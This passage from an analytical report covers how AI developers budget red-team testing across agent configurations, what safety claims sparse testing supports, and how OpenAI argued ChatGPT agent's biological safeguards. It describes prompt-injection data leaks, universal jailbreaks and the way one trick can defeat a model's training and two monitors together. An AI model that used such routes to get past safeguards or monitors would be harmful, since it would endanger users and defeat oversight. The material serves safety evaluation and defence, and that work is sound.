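for email. The next hour should still go to invoices, even though the developer changed something else. With 20 hours for the retest, the best split is about 12 for invoices and eight for email. A team that retested only the connector would miss the larger risk.

A program can cheaply replay attacks that worked before, but the experiment with Llama Guard shows why a retest should also include attacks that used to fail. The team may also need to reconsider attacks it once ruled out, because if the product moves to a more capable model, the new model may be able to decode instructions that the old one couldn't.

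Retests can easily take more time than the original campaign. A product with one significant update a month would need 240 hours of retesting a year at 20 hours per retest, compared with 100 hours of testing before launch. A developer that uses its whole budget before launch will therefore soon be relying on test results from an outdated version of its product.

Changes outside the product can also make the weights wrong. OpenAI plans to revisit its biological threat model if, for example, more capable models become public or contract laboratories become more common.

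### When the weights are wrong

Perhaps the most serious objection to weighting is that the people who choose the weights may be the ones who overlooked the risk. If they give a configuration a weight of zero, it gets no testing hours, however large the budget. A team looking only for attackers would have had little reason to build the environment in which Replit's customer lost a database.

Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, proves a version of this objection. A search plan that is best according to the searcher's own beliefs can have a lower actual chance of finding the target than another plan at every moment of the search. In the two-configuration example, if the only flaw is in email, the "optimal" split finds it 74% of the time and an even split finds it 92% of the time. Hong also proves that the chance of finding the target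 approaches certainty as the search goes on, provided the searcher considered the target's actual location possible. Under that condition, mistaken beliefs do the most damage when the budget is small.

The team can reserve some hours for configurations that the weights would exclude. Setting aside ten of the 100 hours would raise the expected harm left in invoices and email from 0.52 to 0.67. Suppose the team spends one reserved hour on each of ten overlooked configurations, and one of them has a serious flaw, though the team doesn't know in advance which one. The reserve lowers total expected harm if that configuration's true weight is above about 3, which is less than a third of the weight of invoices.

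Choosing some configurations at random also makes it harder for an attacker to predict which ones the team has neglected. But random selection can only draw from configurations that someone has already listed. Outsiders can suggest others, and Ahmad and colleagues say that external testers help broaden the areas that OpenAI's staff choose first. This works only if the developer lets outsiders choose what to test as well as how to test it.

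Small errors in the weights matter less than one might expect, because the best split depends on the logarithm of their ratio. This partly answers another objection, that nobody can estimate the probability of rare, severe harms. If the team believed the weights were 10 and 1 but they were equal, it would put 23 hours in the wrong place and leave expected harm of 0.29 instead of 0.16. That is a real loss, but the plan would still remove most of the harm. An error of a factor of 1,000, however, would be enough to move all 100 hours to one configuration.

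For harms this uncertain, a developer can set a minimum number of testing hours for each severe outcome instead of relying on a precise weight. The developer can also make the outcome less severe. If the small-business agent can't pay more than \$200 without a second person's approval, the developer no longer has to guess how often someone will try to steal \$100,000. The team can then use some of the hours it would have spent testing large payments to check that the limit works.

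A configuration that received few hours of testing hasn't been shown to be safe, whatever rule the team used to allocate those hours. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn against treating a scenario as "verified safe" just because their method stopped choosing it. A team can prevent this mistake by recording the hours and attempts next to each result, including the zeros.

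## What sparse testing allows a developer to claim

Once the testing budget is gone, a developer has to decide what to tell customers about its safeguards. Suppose the red team for the small-business agent has attacked all eight invoice configurations, four of the eight for email, and none of the eight for travel. The developer could base several claims on these tests, but the untested half of the configurations undermines some claims much more than others.

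### Four claims about a safeguard

The easiest claim to support is that a flaw exists. One successful attack is enough if someone can reproduce it and the grader judged it correctly. Further testing can't make the claim false. But a team that finds a flaw in one email configuration doesn't know how many of the other 23 share it.

After patching a flaw, the developer may claim that known attacks now fail. To support this, the team has to replay each attack many times and try rewordings, in case the patch blocks only the original text. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests editing a successful jailbreak into several versions and giving each to a different tester, to measure how well the developer's patches work. Even a thorough replay covers only the attacks already found and the configurations tested. OpenAI's first fix for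 the deep research leak, for example, left another way to send the data out.

A stronger claim is that an attacker needs at least a certain number of hours, say 100, to find a new flaw. Supporting it requires skilled testers who record all their time, including hours when they found nothing. Coverage matters more here because an attacker will look for the easiest route. If testers need 100 hours to hijack the agent through email, but an attacker could do it through travel in five, the claim is wrong by a factor of 20. The effort needed can also fall suddenly when someone publishes a jailbreak that others can copy. Clymer and colleagues would therefore let testers search the internet for jailbreaks and even buy them on black markets, as real attackers can.

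The most ambitious claim is that users cannot cause severe harm. Testing alone can't establish this, because the claim covers every user, technique and configuration, and a single untested route could make it false. The developer also needs reasons to believe that attackers who find a gap would still fail, for example because the model can't do what they want or because the developer would catch them in time.

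### OpenAI's argument about ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a claim of this kind about biological weapons when it released ChatGPT agent. It said that, with its safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". It also acknowledged that people might discover unknown universal jailbreaks after launch. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a universal jailbreak might let an attacker cause severe harm.

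OpenAI's final conclusion was more modest. It considered the risk "sufficiently minimized", mainly because jailbreaks would be hard to find, it might ban people who sought dangerous content, and it expected to learn of publicly discovered jailbreaks and respond to them. The full argument has five steps:

| Step | Evidence | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm would come through two known pathways | Threat modelling with outside experts | Whether the experts missed a serious pathway |
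| An attacker would need the agent for weeks or months | Analysis of how someone would make a weapon | Whether the agent speeds up the work |
| Universal jailbreaks are hard to find | Red teaming by specialists, FAR.AI and UK AISI | How many techniques and configurations the testers tried |
| OpenAI would ban offenders | Two days of red-team traffic | Whether real attackers behave like the testers |
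| OpenAI would patch jailbreaks quickly | A response team, a bounty and monitoring | Whether anyone reports or detects the jailbreak |

The claim that jailbreaks are hard to find depends most directly on coverage. When OpenAI published the system card, it had patched UK AISI's seven universal attacks but was still planning to give UK AISI the updated system for further testing. The patches show at most that those seven attacks now fail. Only a long, unsuccessful search of the patched product would be evidence that an eighth is hard to find.

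The safeguards also support each other less if one trick can defeat several of them. The model's own training produced safe responses to 87.9% of a set of difficult prompts from the biology specialists. If the two monitors, with detection rates of 96% and 84%, independently caught about 80% of the unsafe responses, only about 2.4% of the prompts would succeed. But if the same trick defeated the model's training and both monitors, as many as 12.1% could succeed. These estimates are rough because OpenAI measured the three rates on different sets of prompts. FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure suggests that such a shared failure is realistic.

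Bans may fail for the same reason. OpenAI uses automated scans and human reviewers to find offenders, and a conversation that gets past the monitors may also get past the scans.

OpenAI also considered whether someone could collect dangerous information in small, harmless-looking pieces over several sessions. It judged the risk low because novices in its quiz study had gained little from the agent. But each quiz lasted only an hour, so the study provides little evidence about collection over longer periods.

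Despite these gaps, the argument gives some real reassurance about biological weapons, because an attacker would have to avoid detection repeatedly over a long period. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post comparing four developers, similarly judges that there is decent evidence that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are robust, but not a full safety case.

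The same argument would not work for prompt injection, because a thief who needs only one success doesn't give the developer weeks of suspicious activity to detect. Banning the account would punish the victim, and a patch can't recover stolen files. A developer must therefore rely much more on preventing the first success or limiting the damage it can do.

### What a full safety case contains

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

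Some safety cases don't depend on safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This kind of argument doesn't require finding every jailbreak, but it fails once the model is capable enough to add that risk. OpenAI couldn't use this kind of argument for ChatGPT agent because it had decided, as a precaution, to treat the agent as capable of helping a novice cause severe biological harm.

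Clymer and colleagues, including researchers from Redwood Research and UK AISI, wrote an example for a model that is dangerous without safeguards. The developer asks testers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long they take. If a tester would have been banned, the developer lets them continue but adds the time a real attacker would need to get around the ban.

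The developer then estimates how much this delay reduces the risk:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Here $r$ is the number of harmful requests answered, $Q$ is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and $E(r)$ is the extra time needed to get past the safeguards. The functions $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ give the attacker's chance of success after a given time, without and with safeguards respectively.

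Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and can get ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the attacker needs 80 days for the same chance of success. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 80, the safeguards stop four-fifths of the attackers who would otherwise have persisted long enough.

The result depends heavily on coverage. If the testers missed a route that adds only five days to the attack, the attacker needs 25 days in total. If 45% of attackers would persist that long, the safeguards stop only a tenth of those who would have succeeded without them.

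Clymer and colleagues also plan for the red team to miss something. They simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the acceptable level, so a developer that responded within one month would be in time. The numbers are illustrative, and a real developer would need to estimate how many people attempt such attacks and how long they persist.

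The approach works best when harm takes a long time and there are few ways to cause it. Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open question. They also warn that it is hard to write a representative set of requests when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing a harmful task that should be especially easy to get help with. If testers can't jailbreak the model for that task, they probably can't jailbreak it for the others. The developer still has to show that the chosen task is among the easiest.

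There is no standard method for writing safety cases for frontier AI systems, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that it doesn't yet know the best way to write them.

### From tested to untested configurations

Any claim about a whole product involves extrapolation, because the team has tested only part of it. Extrapolation is most reasonable when ordinary code enforces the same rule everywhere. If the payment service rejects any payment over \$200, and every payment goes through that service, the limit should work for an email task even if the team tested it only on invoice tasks. The developer has to check that no configuration can reach the bank by another route.

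A developer can also test a configuration that should be easier to attack than the untested ones. An agent that resists attacks with its browser on and confirmations off will probably resist the same attacks with the browser off and confirmations on, since the attacker has fewer tools to exploit and must also get past the confirmations. But which configuration is easier to attack can differ between models, as it did for tool use and computer use in Gray Swan's indirect-injection contest.

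A developer also needs to justify small differences between the test and the product. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer patches vulnerabilities once a day after launch, but during the test it also patches after every three successful requests. The tested safeguards are therefore stronger than the real ones. Clymer and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter if a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day, which is what experts judge in their example. If the experts are wrong, the test overstates how safe the product is.

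SecureBio reduces this problem by testing versions as close as possible to the released configuration, including its tools and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters, to learn what the model could do if someone got past them.

Extrapolation is much riskier when resistance depends on the model's own judgement. OpenAI's published scores for ChatGPT agent show why:

| Test | Resisted or refused | Failed |
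|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions on synthetic web pages, text browser | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Planted instructions that required fetching data, visual browser | 67% | 33% |
| User requests for prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling | 97% | 3% |
| User requests for high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 11% |

A developer who used the synthetic pages to predict data theft through the visual browser would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of 66. The two tests differ in the browser, the source of the attacks and the attacker's goal, so a reader can't tell from the scores which difference mattered. Refusals also differed between two kinds of financial request that seem closely related.

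Results from an earlier product can also mislead a developer about its successor. Operator with o3 refused 98% of the high-stakes financial tasks, a failure rate of 2%, but its successor's failure rate was 11%. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks were in the test, so some of this gap may be due to chance.

The best check is a held-out test, in which the team predicts the results for configurations it hasn't attacked, then attacks them and compares. In OpenAI's held-out tests of GPT-5.6, learning from one set of attacks helped the model resist others, but far from perfectly.

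A held-out test needs enough cases to be useful. If the small-business team picks four untested configurations at random and predicts all four correctly, its predictions could still be wrong for up to 53% of similar configurations, at 95% confidence. The held-out cases also have to differ from the tested ones in the relevant way, because holding back a few email scenarios shows little about whether the predictions hold for travel scenarios.

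No held-out test can include attacks that nobody has invented. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. It makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best.

### What to do when tests can't cover the product

Some developers are automating more of their testing. People can't keep up with a product whose tools change every day, but a program can rerun thousands of attacks after each update. One automated attacker, GPT-Red, also did better than human testers, and its attacks helped train GPT-5.6. Real attackers can automate their searches too, so a developer that relies mainly on people may fall behind. More testing gives a developer stronger evidence that known attacks fail and that new ones take effort to find.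 But automated testing covers only the scenarios somebody has built, so it can't show that severe harm is impossible.

Others would contain the agent so that fewer attacks matter. NVIDIA recommends controls outside the model as the first line of defence, because instructions to the model and checks by a second model both rely on language models, which are unreliable. An operating system rule that stops the agent from writing outside one folder works the same way however an attacker got the model to try. NVIDIA also wants nothing to be able to run from that folder, because an attacker who can edit a settings file or a skill may get another program to run their code. The developer can then test whether the limit holds without trying every text that might lead the agent to cross it.

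OpenAI combined several limits of this kind when it launched ChatGPT agent:

| Limit at launch | What it prevented |
|---|---|
| Memory turned off | Stealing information that ChatGPT remembered from earlier conversations |
| Terminal could only download images, certain datasets and related information | Sending requests from the terminal to arbitrary services |
| Watch Mode on sensitive sites | Continuing to work in an email or bank account after the user left |

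If customers could have turned each limit on or off, the product would have had eight times as many configurations. More importantly, the limits ruled out some of the worst outcomes in the remaining configurations.

The limits still needed testing. A download request can carry data in its URL, as in the deep research leak, so a red team should check whether an attacker could misuse the terminal's permitted downloads. Watch Mode can detect that a user has become inactive or moved to another page, but someone can keep the page open without paying attention. The browser could also still reach most of the web.

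OpenAI said it might revisit all three limits. A developer that lifts a limit loses the part of its safety argument that depended on that limit. ChatGPT Work can run on a schedule while the user is away, so OpenAI can't assume that someone is watching those tasks.

A developer can also stage the release by giving the product to a small group, studying how they use it and then expanding access. Only this approach can show how real customers combine tools before everyone has the product, and it limits the damage from any flaw the red team missed. It can also give defenders time to prepare. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits Anthropic's early access for selected companies and government agencies with helping them find and protect exposed systems before a wider release.

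But early users may not resemble the attackers who arrive later, so a trouble-free trial with vetted companies is weak evidence about anonymous users who want to cause harm. SecureBio reports that when Anthropic released its Fable model to the public two months afterwards, fears that people could get around its safeguards left government officials improvising a response. Developers who take this approach also learn about some failures only after those failures have hurt customers, which is easier to justify for a mistaken booking than for an irreversible loss.

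The most cautious position is to withhold the product until the developer can support its claim. Outsiders bear much of the risk but can't inspect the tests, so it seems fair to expect the developer to provide the evidence. If the possible harm is severe enough, a patch will come too late. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example follows this rule and doesn't release the model if its estimated risk is above the threshold.

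Deciding how much evidence to require is difficult. A developer that had to test every configuration could never release a product with thousands of connectors. Clymer and colleagues also worry that evaluations built on overly pessimistic assumptions will "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

A developer can combine these approaches by withholding the configurations it can't defend, containing the rest, and using automated attacks to check that the limits work. For example, the small-business agent could launch with invoices and leave travel for a later release. Staged access is most useful for flaws that would cause small, reversible losses. If a flaw could cause severe harm, the developer needs stronger evidence before giving anyone access.

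### What official guidance asks developers to document

Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer works through five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what assumptions the developer is making.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
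3. Gather evidence such as red-team results, with outsiders either producing it or reviewing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will invent new attacks.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are enough, and preferably share the explanation with outside reviewers.

Stating the requirement first makes it harder for the developer to adjust its claim to fit whatever the tests covered. The developer still has to justify how much testing is enough. The principles concern misuse by users, so a developer would need to adapt them for prompt injection.

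CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but that companies can use it to help comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

These companies must give the EU's AI Office a report on their model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that they must keep detailed records for at least ten years and publish summaries when needed to reduce risks.

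The code also affects what developers test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that evaluations must match both the abilities of likely attackers and how the developer expects people to use the model, for example by adapting the tools in the test. The institute's companion document, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), describes a requirement for independent evaluators, who should get access to the model versions with the fewest safety measures. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

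However, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies this chapter to providers of models, not to providers of AI systems. A small company that builds an agent on somebody else's model would therefore fall outside it, even though it chooses the agent's connectors and permissions.

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, comes closer to asking for configuration coverage in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper recommends that developers report on the adequacy of their safeguards once for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model. This would suit a model such as GPT-6 Astra, whose monitor can pause the agent in ChatGPT but not on some API requests. A developer would still have to decide which configurations are major, and an attacker might prefer one that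 the developer considered minor.

### A model claim

If a developer writes only that "extensive red teaming found no serious flaws," customers can't tell whether anyone tested the product they plan to use. The claim below, for the invented small-business agent, separates what the team tested from what it didn't, and a limit enforced by code from the model's resistance to attacks. Under the earlier assumptions, the tests supporting this claim would cost at most about \$31,000 with GPT-6 Astra, excluding the testers' time.

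> In version 3.2, an outsider who can email a customer or edit a web page the agent reads is unlikely to cause a fraudulent payment during an invoice task. Testers attacked all eight invoice configurations, using 20 scenarios in each, up to 25 attempts per scenario, and all six classes of injection technique. They knew how the agent worked and saw the result of each attempt, but couldn't see the injection monitor's reasoning. Every safeguard in the released product was on, except for confirmations in the four configurations that let customers turn them off. No scenario led to a fraudulent payment. If the 160 scenarios are a random sample of those that customers will face, attackers of similar skill would succeed within 25 attempts in fewer than 1.9% of them, at 95% confidence. Testers also attacked the four email configurations without confirmations and leaked mail in nine of 80 scenarios.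 After a patch, they ran the nine attacks and ten rewordings of each 22 times apiece, and all failed, but other attacks may still work. The payment service rejects any payment over \$200 unless a second person approves it, and staff checked this limit in all 24 configurations. Nobody attacked the other four email configurations or the eight travel configurations, so this claim doesn't cover resistance to attacks there. The developer will repeat the tests before relying on this claim for a version with a different model, connector or safeguard.
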